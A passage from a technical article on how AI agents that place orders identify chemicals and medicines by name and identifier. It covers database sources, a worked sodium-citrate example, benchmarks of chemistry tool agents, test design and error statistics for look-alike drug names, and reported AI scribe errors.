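The model could still choose the wrong candidate. When Chen and colleagues replaced the numbers drawn on the figures with a text list of positions, the share of molecules taken from the wrong reaction rose from 1.8% to 3.4%, so the way an agent presents the candidates may affect how often the model picks the right one.

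A model that has to recall facts about a substance should receive its name along with the identifier, because Saadi and Wang found that adding a correct name restored most of the accuracy lost when only SMILES was given.

### Choosing the source

| Source | Good for | Coverage | Access | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAS Common Chemistry | Checking the CAS number of a common chemical | Nearly 500,000 substances (2021) | Free for noncommercial use | Less common reagents, and the SMILES strings of salts |
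| PubChem | Finding synonyms, structures and related forms | More than 110 million structures (2023) | Free | Errors in data that others submit, and missing stereochemistry |
| RxNorm | Identifying a medicine with its strength and dose form | Medicines sold in the United States | Free web service | Many foreign products and most laboratory reagents |
| OPSIN and RDKit | Converting IUPAC names and comparing structures | Any name or structure that follows the rules they support | Free, and run without a database | Brand names, most common names and abbreviations |

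CAS Common Chemistry is the most authoritative free source of CAS numbers, because CAS assigns them. According to Jacobs and colleagues, it accepts a name, a CAS number, SMILES, an InChI or an InChIKey, and programs can query it directly. It supports only exact searches, apart from a wildcard at the end of the query, so a search for prednisone won't return prednisolone. The license excludes commercial use, so a company that sells an ordering agent would need a separate agreement with CAS.

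SMILES strings in CAS databases are less reliable for salts. Glüge, McNeill and Scheringer (2023), in *Getting the SMILES right*, found that SciFinder, the paid service for searching the CAS registry, gives the ratio of a salt's ions in its name and formula but not in its SMILES. The string for a disodium salt therefore has only one sodium. They report the same problem in CAS Common Chemistry.

PubChem covers far more chemicals but depends on what others submit. It had 996 data sources in June 2024, according to *Glycoscience data content in the NCBI Glycans and PubChem*. Kim explains that PubChem keeps submissions in a collection called Substance and uses them to build another called Compound, which has one record for each distinct structure. An agent should use the Compound number as the chemical's identifier, because many Substance records can describe the same chemical. PubChem can also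 list a compound's stereoisomers, which helps when the agent has to check the form.

Runcie and colleagues note that PubChem's IUPAC names come from a program called Lexichem. If a record has the wrong structure, the program will generate a correct name for that wrong structure, so a match between the name and the structure is not an independent check that the structure is right.

Software that converts chemical names to structures can fail on abbreviations. *Chemistry by Design (CbyD)* (2026), a dataset of published syntheses, reports that the drawing program ChemDraw read reagent abbreviations letter by letter and turned them into meaningless structures. This was the most widespread failure in the project's extraction work. The project replaced ChemDraw's interpretations with a chemist-checked dictionary that gives each abbreviation one definition. A laboratory could make a similar list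 of the abbreviations it uses, as long as it leaves out those with two meanings, such as DMF.

If the user supplies both a name and a CAS number, the agent should look up both. *How to crack a SMILES* presents MoleculeResolver, a program that sends an identifier to up to nine services and compares the structures they return. In the paper's tests, CAS numbers led to the right structure more reliably than names. The paper recommends searching by the CAS number when it is known to be correct, but suggests comparing the results of both searches may be safest.

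### An order for sodium citrate

Suppose a laboratory worker writes, "Please order 500 g of sodium citrate for a buffer." The agent stores this sentence unchanged. Because the request is for a reagent, the agent searches CAS Common Chemistry and PubChem. If a clinic had sent the request, the agent would start with RxNorm, because "sodium citrate" might mean a solution that stops blood from clotting or an oral liquid that also contains citric acid.

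Citric acid has three acidic hydrogen atoms, and sodium can replace one, two or all three. Some of the resulting salts also form hydrates. The main candidates are:

| Candidate | Sodium atoms per citrate | CAS number | Molar mass (g/mol) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monosodium citrate, anhydrous | 1 | 18996-35-5 | 214.1 |
| Disodium citrate, anhydrous | 2 | 144-33-2 | 236.1 |
| Trisodium citrate, anhydrous | 3 | 68-04-2 | 258.1 |
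| Trisodium citrate dihydrate | 3 | 6132-04-3 | 294.1 |

CAS also assigns a number, 994-36-5, to sodium citrate with an unspecified amount of sodium. An agent that accepted 994-36-5 would have an exact name match and a genuine CAS number but still wouldn't know which product to buy.

Chemists often mean the trisodium salt when they write "sodium citrate", and it is commonly bought as the dihydrate. The dihydrate is therefore a reasonable guess, but nothing in the request confirms it. The agent could check the laboratory's last order for a second identifier. If that order was for 6132-04-3, the dihydrate's CAS number, the guess is more likely to be right, though the new buffer may follow a different method.

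Comparing structures from CAS Common Chemistry probably wouldn't distinguish the monosodium, disodium and trisodium salts. Its SMILES strings leave out the ratio of the ions, so all three salts may have the same string. The agent would need to compare their formulas instead.

The purpose doesn't settle the question either, because a chemist can make a citrate buffer from any of these salts by adding the right amount of acid or base. But a written method usually assumes one of them. Suppose it calls for 29.41 g of the dihydrate per liter, which gives a 0.1 M solution. The same weight of the anhydrous salt gives:

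29.41 g ÷ 258.1 g/mol ÷ 1 L = 0.114 M

This solution is 14% too strong. Monosodium citrate would cause a larger problem, because it makes an acidic solution while trisodium citrate makes a slightly alkaline one.

Before ordering, the agent should ask the worker a question such as "What CAS number or formula weight does your method give for sodium citrate?" If the worker replies "294.1", the agent can match this to trisodium citrate dihydrate and search the supplier's catalog for its CAS number, 6132-04-3. It should then check that the product page lists the same number and a 500 g pack. If the worker doesn't know, the agent should hold the order until someone has checked the method.

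The agent stores the CAS number 6132-04-3 with the original words "sodium citrate" and the worker's reply. If the supplier is out of stock and offers the anhydrous salt, the agent can tell from the different CAS number that this is a substitution, and has to raise it with the worker. If the order had listed only "sodium citrate", the substitution would have gone unnoticed.

### How chemistry agents use lookup tools

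Developers have connected language models to chemical databases since at least 2023. *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools* (Bran, Cox and colleagues, 2023) describes ChemCrow, which gave GPT-4 access to 18 tools, including Name2SMILES. The model chooses a tool and writes its input, and a program runs the tool and returns the result.

Chemists generally preferred ChemCrow's answers to those of GPT-4 alone, especially on harder tasks. The test covered 14 tasks and scored whole answers, so it doesn't show how much ChemCrow's tools improved identification. When GPT-4 graded the same answers, it preferred its own, apparently because they were fluent and looked complete. A developer testing an agent's lookups should therefore use a program to compare identifiers rather than ask a language model to grade the answers.

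For SynAsk, a platform for organic chemistry, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model from the Qwen family to treat SMILES strings and CAS numbers as chemical identifiers instead of ordinary words and digits. SynAsk's tools can look up the CAS number or SMILES string for a name and convert either one back to a name.

However, SynAsk doesn't always use these tools. The model first answers from a collection of documents and its own knowledge, and calls the tools only if it judges that answer inadequate. A model that has mistaken antazoline for naphazoline may still judge its answer good enough, so an agent that acts on names should have to look them up every time.

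The clearest measured gain comes from Yu, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *ChemToolAgent*, who built an agent with 29 tools, including a PubChem search. They tested it on 50 SMILES strings that needed IUPAC names:

| Setup | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0% | 2% |
| ChemCrow | 2% | 2% |
| ChemToolAgent | 70% | 70% |

ChemCrow hardly improved on the models alone, so having chemistry tools isn't enough if none of them does the required conversion well. The 70% may overstate how well a lookup works for new substances, because the reference names came from PubChem, where the agent could sometimes find the expected answer.

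The tools didn't help with high school and college chemistry exam questions, where GPT-4o got 80.5% right alone and 71.0% as part of ChemToolAgent. Yu and colleagues suggest that choosing tools and reading their output distracted the model from the chemistry. An agent can avoid some of this distraction by looking up the identifier in a separate step before the model starts the rest of the task.

Lookup tools can also help with abbreviations. *AI-driven ionic liquid discovery with unified chemical intelligence* (2025) tested an agent on 50 common abbreviations for ions, the charged particles that make up salts. The agent got 92.0% right under the strictest marking, more than GPT-5, the most accurate of the language models tested alone. With 50 abbreviations, each one changes the score by two percentage points.

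In *Large language models transform organic synthesis from reaction prediction to automation*, a review updated to September 2026, Kumar, Kumar and Lagun (2025) argue that a result should be credited to the complete system unless researchers test its parts separately. Hu and colleagues report that search engines and professional chemistry software can reach near-perfect accuracy on simple identification questions, while models alone struggled with names and SMILES. The model is therefore needed mainly to send the right query to the right tool, which it sometimes fails to do.

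### When the model looks up the wrong name

Bran and colleagues warn that even a good tool is useless if the agent gives it "garbage inputs". If the model replaces "antazoline" with "naphazoline" before the search, a perfect lookup still returns the wrong drug.

Sending the user's exact words to the search prevents this error. Storing the request also lets a program check the final record for the original name. If the name isn't there, the agent has to explain the difference or ask the user.

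An agent may also skip the right tool. In an example from *ChemGraph* (2025), a framework for computational chemistry, the model didn't use the tool that converts names to SMILES until a person told it to. Its output had described the tool as meant for common names and the name it was given as a long systematic one. *One Policy Is Enough* (2026) points out that many chemistry tools look alike but make different assumptions or need different inputs. A fixed program can choose the tool instead of the model, trying OPSIN for a systematic name and a database for any other.

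The program should also determine what happens when none of the tools can resolve a name. *ElectroChemLLM* (2026) describes a system that extracts data from electrochemistry papers. If its chemistry tools can't resolve a name, the system tries a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, and sends the name to human experts only if the model fails too. This saves the experts' time, but if the model returns a wrong structure, the system treats the name as resolved and the experts don't see the error. If an agent places orders, any name its tools can't resolve should go straight to a person.

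None of this helps if the user typed the wrong name, such as cycloserine for cyclosporine. The agent can catch this mistake only by checking the name against the purpose, as the hospital alerts did. It therefore has to collect the purpose before it acts, and a request without one has less protection.

### When databases disagree

Glüge and colleagues measured how often databases attach the wrong structure to a CAS number. They began with 8,590 organic chemicals registered with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), leaving out mixtures. Where possible, they used each chemical's CAS number to find its structure in PubChem and in CompTox, a database run by the US Environmental Protection Agency. They converted the SMILES strings into InChIs and compared them with ECHA's InChIs. When the structures didn't match, they looked for the right one in SciFinder.

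| Database | Entries with a structure | Inconsistent | Share inconsistent | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECHA | 8,109 | 346 | 4.3% | 21 |
| CompTox | 6,564 | 197 | 3.0% | 9 |
| PubChem | 6,989 | 193 | 2.8% | 18 |
| All three | 21,662 | 736 | 3.4% | 48 |

The total of 736 is the number of database entries, so a chemical with errors in two databases counts twice. Missing stereochemistry caused most of PubChem's inconsistencies. In the other two databases, most of the inconsistent entries had a different structure altogether. Some ECHA entries showed two components under a CAS number that belonged to only one of them.

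An agent can't resolve these conflicts by always trusting the same kind of identifier. For the 346 inconsistent ECHA entries, the researchers converted the chemical name into a structure. That structure matched the CAS number in 39% of entries, the listed SMILES in 16%, and neither in 14%. The software couldn't convert the name in the other 31%. Only the company that registered the chemical knows which chemical it meant.

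The researchers collected the data in 2021 and 2022, and the databases have changed since. By June 2022, ECHA had removed 28 of the inconsistent SMILES strings and changed six others. The study also covered industrial chemicals, so error rates for common medicines could be quite different.

An agent is less likely to act on the wrong substance if it checks a name against more sources. In its tests, *How to crack a SMILES* found that requiring more lookup services to agree made the accepted structures more accurate, but fewer identifiers passed. This tradeoff is acceptable for an agent, because it can ask about an identifier that fails instead of placing a wrong order.

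Agreement between sources is weaker evidence when they share data. PubChem, CompTox and CAS Common Chemistry exchange information about synonyms and CAS numbers. Jacobs and colleagues describe how PubChem uses CAS Common Chemistry to check its own records. If all three give the same structure, it may come from a single entry. The label on a bottle or a number in the user's written method can be a more independent check.

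MoleculeResolver has rules for choosing a structure when the services disagree, but some would be unsafe for an agent. It first takes the structure that most services return. If a conflict remains and the structures differ only in stereochemistry, it chooses the more detailed one. Given citalopram from one service and escitalopram from another, this rule would select escitalopram. If no other rule resolves the conflict, the program takes the SMILES string that comes first alphabetically, with an optional warning.

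These rules suit someone processing thousands of chemicals who can tolerate a few errors. An agent about to place an order should instead stop and show the user the conflicting records.

### Substances without a single structure

Comparing structures works best for single compounds. Glüge and colleagues checked only 37% of the substances in ECHA's database. They left out mixtures, materials whose composition varies, and other groups such as inorganic chemicals, and they expect the remaining substances to be harder to check.

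Biological medicines are also hard to match to a single identifier. An antibody is a large protein with attached sugars that vary slightly from one molecule to the next, so no single SMILES string describes everything in the vial. Two companies can also make very similar versions of a biological medicine, and a pharmacist may need to know which one the prescriber wants. In the United States, some of these versions have a four-letter suffix in their names, as in insulin glargine-yfgn.

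For these substances, the agent should identify the product instead of a molecule. A medicine's RxNorm code can serve as the main identifier, with the manufacturer and the package barcode as further checks. To identify a laboratory mixture, the agent can use the supplier's catalog number and the concentration. These checks are weaker than comparing structures because no one can calculate a catalog number from the bottle's contents, so the agent has to rely on the supplier's records.

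Specifying the kind of substance can help even when the substance has a structure. *How to crack a SMILES* lets the user state whether to expect a neutral compound, an ion, a salt or a mixture. On a test set of mostly salts and acids, this improved the combined score for precision and recall by up to 5%.

### When users approve without reading

To keep users from approving requests out of habit, an agent should skip confirmation when the name, the form and an independent identifier all agree and a mistake would do little harm.

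Chen and colleagues tested a version of this idea. A separate program estimated how likely each extracted reaction was to be correct, and four people reviewed the results. Checking every reaction took about 11 minutes per figure and produced 99.4% accuracy. Checking only the 35% of reactions with the lowest scores took about four minutes and produced 96.6% accuracy.

The separate scores were much better calibrated than the language model's stated confidence. An agent should therefore use evidence from the search, such as the number of candidates or a conflict between databases, to decide when to ask for clarification, instead of asking the model how sure it is.

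Selective checking works least well when the wrong answer looks normal. The scoring program flagged 99% of the incorrect reactions that had an unfinished structure, but only 86% of those in which the system had misread a molecule as another valid one. A look-alike drug is also a valid substance with a complete record, so a person should check every order for medicines that could cause serious harm, whatever the score.

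A user can easily say yes to "Order sodium citrate?" without checking. The smartphone app in Bangladesh created the same risk when it suggested "Relaxo" for Rolac. If the agent instead asks for the CAS number or formula weight given in the method, the user has to look at the method. The user can still copy the wrong line, but the agent can compare the answer with its list of candidates and ask again if nothing matches.

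## Measuring how often a system confuses names and how much harm could follow

Nobody seems to have tested the full procedure for getting from a name to an order. A hospital, laboratory or developer that adopts it therefore needs to measure how often its own system picks the wrong substance. The test requires a list of requests, the correct identifier for each one, and a copy of the ordering system that can't send anything to a supplier or a patient.

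### What to put in the test

| Type of request | Example | Right outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Confusable pair | "Order cycloserine", with cyclosporine also in the catalog | Orders cycloserine |
| Matched control | The same request, with tacrolimus in the catalog instead of cyclosporine | Orders cycloserine |
| Absent substance | "Order prednisone", with only prednisolone in the catalog | Reports that prednisone is missing |
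| Unstated form | "Order 500 g of sodium citrate" | Asks which salt and hydrate |
| Conflicting identifiers | "Order prednisone, CAS 50-24-8" (prednisolone's number) | Points out the conflict |

The controls show how many errors come from similar names. Tacrolimus can serve as a control because it prevents rejection of a transplanted organ, as cyclosporine does, but its name looks nothing like cycloserine. Suppose a system orders the look-alike drug in 12 of 300 trials (4%) and the control drug in 3 of 300 (1%). Similar names then probably account for about three of the four percentage points, and something else, such as a faulty order form, accounts for the rest.

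The confusable pairs can come from the FDA and ISMP warning lists, plus pairs that share an affix and any similar names in the organization's own stock.

The test should request both drugs in each pair and score the common and rare names separately, because a system that always orders the more common drug will get half of these requests right.

Cases where one of the two substances is missing need separate trials, because a system may handle a pair correctly only when both names are available. The Pharmaceutical Journal describes allergy screens that list individual drugs instead of groups, so typing "penicill" brings up only penicillamine.

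If users will speak their orders, the test should include speech. ECRI's *Can We Ensure Medication Safety with the Use of Speech Recognition Software?* recommends testing sound-alike pairs, such as clonazepam and clobazam, with a range of speakers and with background noise like that in emergency departments.

The buyer, rather than the seller, should run the test. When Ontario was choosing AI scribes, the vendors processed two simulated recordings on their own and sent in the notes. The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario warned that the vendors could have run the recordings several times or altered the results.

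### What to count

This table shows invented results from 600 trials. In 400 of them the request was clear, and in the other 200 the system should have asked a question or reported a problem.

| Measure | What it counts | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong-substance rate | Orders for a different substance | 18 of 600 trials (3%) |
| Wrong-form rate | Orders for the right substance in the wrong form | 12 of 150 trials where the form mattered (8%) |
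| Silent substitution rate | Orders for the wrong substance or form without telling the user | 24 of 600 trials (4%) |
| Correct clarification rate | Questions or warnings when the request needed one | 170 of 200 trials (85%) |
| Needless clarification rate | Questions about a clear request | 32 of 400 trials (8%) |

The system made 30 substitutions and notified the user of six of them. Those six are still errors, but the user has a chance to cancel the order.

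A lucky guess shouldn't count as a success. If the system orders trisodium citrate dihydrate without asking which compound the laboratory wants, it has made a mistake even if the order turns out to be right.

Needless questions matter because a system could avoid every wrong order by asking about every order, but its users would soon stop reading the questions. Models tend to make different mistakes. *Harmonizing organ-at-risk structure names using open-source large language models* tested how well models match hospitals' organ names to a standard list. Llama 3.3 rarely answered "no match" wrongly, and more often chose the wrong organ or side of the body. For three other models, a wrong "no match" was the most common error.

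### Scoring the order as well as the reply

An agent can write "I've ordered prednisone" but send the code for prednisolone. It can also send the right code to inventory software that substitutes the nearest product. A test that scores only the reply would miss both errors. Such a test could also penalize an agent that mentions the wrong drug while working but corrects itself before ordering.

A program should therefore compare the identifier in the final order with the answer key. The reply still needs a score because it shows whether the system disclosed a substitution, and because a person may act on the reply alone.

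Comparing identifiers also makes the result depend less on who does the scoring. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes and used AI models to review possible errors in the notes. The same model upheld 9.3% of a sample of possible errors when given strict instructions and 79.0% of that sample when given lenient ones.

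A tester can't use identifiers to answer some questions, such as whether a request was clear enough to act on. The tester should write rules for those cases before seeing any results, and publish the rules with the error rates.

### How many trials are enough

A test with no errors doesn't prove that the error rate is zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of getting through *n* independent trials without an error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper bound with 95% confidence is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

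(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

If a system makes no errors in 300 trials, the upper bound on its error rate is therefore about 1%. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without an error. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the same rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, provided they have more than 30 cases. Some statistics software reports a two-sided interval instead, which raises the upper bound for 300 trials to about 1.2%.

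Even one error makes the required test much longer:

| Errors found | Trials for a bound of 1% | Trials for a bound of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 470 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 |

Pharmacies dispense the wrong drug in about one of every thousand orders. A system with exactly that error rate has only a 5% chance of completing 3,000 trials without an error, while a system that makes one error per 10,000 orders has about a 74% chance. A system therefore needs an error rate far below one in a thousand to pass this test reliably.

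An error rate from a test full of confusable names is also not the rate for everyday orders. Suppose, with invented figures, that 2% of a hospital's orders involve such names, and that the system gets 3% of these wrong and 0.1% of the others:

0.02 × 0.03 + 0.98 × 0.001 = 0.0016

That is 1.6 errors per 1,000 orders (0.16%), far below the 3% in the test. The hospital needs a random sample of its real requests to estimate the everyday rate, and it should test the difficult pairs separately.

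### Why repeating a prompt adds little

The 3 ÷ *n* rule requires independent trials. Asking about cycloserine 300 times doesn't meet this condition, because a model that gets the name right once will probably get it right again. The result is almost no evidence of how the model handles other names.

*Identification of kidney-related medications using AI from self-captured pill images* shows the same dependence with photographs. ChatGPT-4 identified 22 of 25 pills correctly and got the same three wrong in every version tested. Showing it each pill four times would have produced 100 answers about only 25 pills.

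Errors can also cluster on one name. In *AI-Powered Drug Classification and Indication Mapping for Pharmacoepidemiologic Studies*, GPT-4o processed 200 drug entries and made major mistakes in 15 and minor ones in 10. Pregabalin, a medicine for nerve pain and epilepsy, was involved in the errors more often than any other drug.

A standard formula estimates how many independent trials a set of repeats is worth:

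effective trials = total trials ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

Here *m* is the number of prompts per pair and *r* is the correlation between results for the same pair. If *r* is 0, the prompts are independent, and if it is 1, every prompt about a pair gives the same result. For 30 pairs with 10 prompts each and an invented correlation of 0.8:

300 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.8) = 37

With no errors, the upper bound is then about 8% rather than 1%. Because *r* can't be estimated from a test without errors, the safest choice is to count each pair once. A perfect score on the 95 pairs that Karet studied would then give an upper bound of about 3%.

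Errors on different pairs can also be related. A model that confuses two drugs ending in -azepam may well confuse others with that ending, so a tester should also report results by affix. Fox and colleagues handled a similar problem by resampling whole consultations to calculate their margins of error. In one error category, all 18 of their findings came from a single consultation.

Repeating a prompt can still show whether a model gets a particular name wrong every time or only occasionally. An occasional error is easier to miss in a short test.

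### Weighing errors by the harm they could do

A system that makes fewer errors can still be more dangerous. In *Large language models management of complex medication regimens*, clinicians reviewed models' advice on seven patient cases. Llama-2-70b had a median of 48 errors and Claude-2 had 34, but clinicians judged Claude-2's advice potentially life-threatening in 57.1% of their ratings, compared with 28.6% for Llama-2-70b. These models are old and they made many kinds of errors, but a system that confuses fewer names could likewise be more dangerous than one that confuses more.

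Four things largely determine how much harm a mix-up can do:

- **The difference between the substances.** Prednisone and prednisolone have nearly the same effect. A transplant patient who gets cycloserine instead of cyclosporine takes an unnecessary antibiotic and also misses the drug that prevents rejection.
- **The dose.** A normal dose of liposomal amphotericin B is dangerous if the vial holds the conventional product.
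- **Whether anyone can undo it.** A laboratory can return an unopened bottle of the wrong reagent, but a nurse can't take back an injection.
- **The chance that a later check catches it.** A pharmacist may question cycloserine for a patient without tuberculosis.

A simple way to combine these is:

expected harm = wrong orders × share not caught × harm score

The harm score covers the first three factors. All the figures in this comparison are invented:

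| | Prednisolone for prednisone | Cycloserine for cyclosporine |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong orders per 10,000 | 100 | 2 |
| Share that later checks miss | 90% | 50% |
| Errors that reach a patient | 90 | 1 |
| Harm score per error | 1 | 500 |
| Expected harm | 90 | 500 |

The prednisone error is 50 times as common, but the cyclosporine error causes more than five times as much expected harm. If a new pharmacy check caught 95% of the cyclosporine errors, their expected harm would fall to 2 × 0.05 × 500 = 50, which is less than that of the prednisone errors.

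The ranking also depends on the harm scores. In the original example, it reverses if the score for the cyclosporine error is below 90. Clinicians won't always agree on such scores. A physician graded 20 missing facts for Fox and colleagues on a written three-level scale. The grades matched the reference for 14 facts and were one level off for the other six. At least two people should therefore score each error, without knowing which system made it.

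The share of errors that later checks miss is easier to measure, because a hospital can plant wrong orders in a simulation and count how many its pharmacists miss.

A single total score can hide a serious weakness. In Ontario's selection process, note accuracy made up only 4% of the total, and a scribe could score zero on it and still be approved. A buyer can prevent this by setting a separate limit on the most dangerous errors that applies whatever the total score.

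### Incidents involving real patients

A search for incidents from 2025 and 2026 found no confirmed case, with the drugs identified, in which an AI system substituted one medicine for another because their names were similar, and no such case involving laboratory chemicals.

The closest example is the case in England in which an AI scribe replaced a prescribed drug with one that had a similar name. The Next Web attributes it to a warning from the patient watchdog Healthwatch England, reported by the *Guardian*, but doesn't name the drugs or report whether the patient took the wrong one. Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) describes a patient who noticed a wrong diagnosis in an AI summary, but doesn't mention the drug error. The report also notes that nobody yet knows whether AI scribes make more or fewer mistakes than clinicians who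 write their own notes.

A 2024 ECRI article describes a prescriber who meant to order prochlorperazine, a nausea medicine, using speech recognition but ordered procarbazine, a cancer drug. The software showed a list of drugs, and the prescriber picked the wrong one. Nobody knows which name the prescriber dictated, so the mistake may have been entirely human. A pharmacist noticed that the patient had no history of cancer and called the prescriber, who canceled the order.

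In other real cases, AI software added false information, but there is no sign that similar names were the cause. *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record* (Gefen, 2026) describes a patient whose medical letter listed a drug she had never taken. The Next Web describes a scribe that recorded a doctor as advising a patient to continue Prozac, though the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed it. Fortune (2025) describes an AI summary that gave a healthy man a false diagnosis of diabetes. He received an appointment letter as a result, and a nurse questioned the diagnosis at a blood test the next day.

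Tests have produced clearer examples of drug substitutions. In the simulated consultations that Fox and colleagues used, one scribe changed Cetraben, a skin moisturizer, to cetirizine, an antihistamine, probably because the names start with the same three letters. The same scribe replaced ibuprofen with nifedipine, a blood pressure drug, but Fox and colleagues don't explain why. The wrong drugs in Ontario's test also came from simulated conversations, so neither study put real patients at risk.

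The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that such errors are rare. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied written feedback on a scribe that 470 physicians used in 50,123 patient visits at a large US hospital system. Of the safety-related comments, 72 (18.5%) described medication errors. These included misspelled names and wrong doses, but the study doesn't report whether any of the wrong names belonged to another drug. Only 55 physicians sent written feedback, and a doctor who corrects a drug name in a draft note may see no reason to report it.
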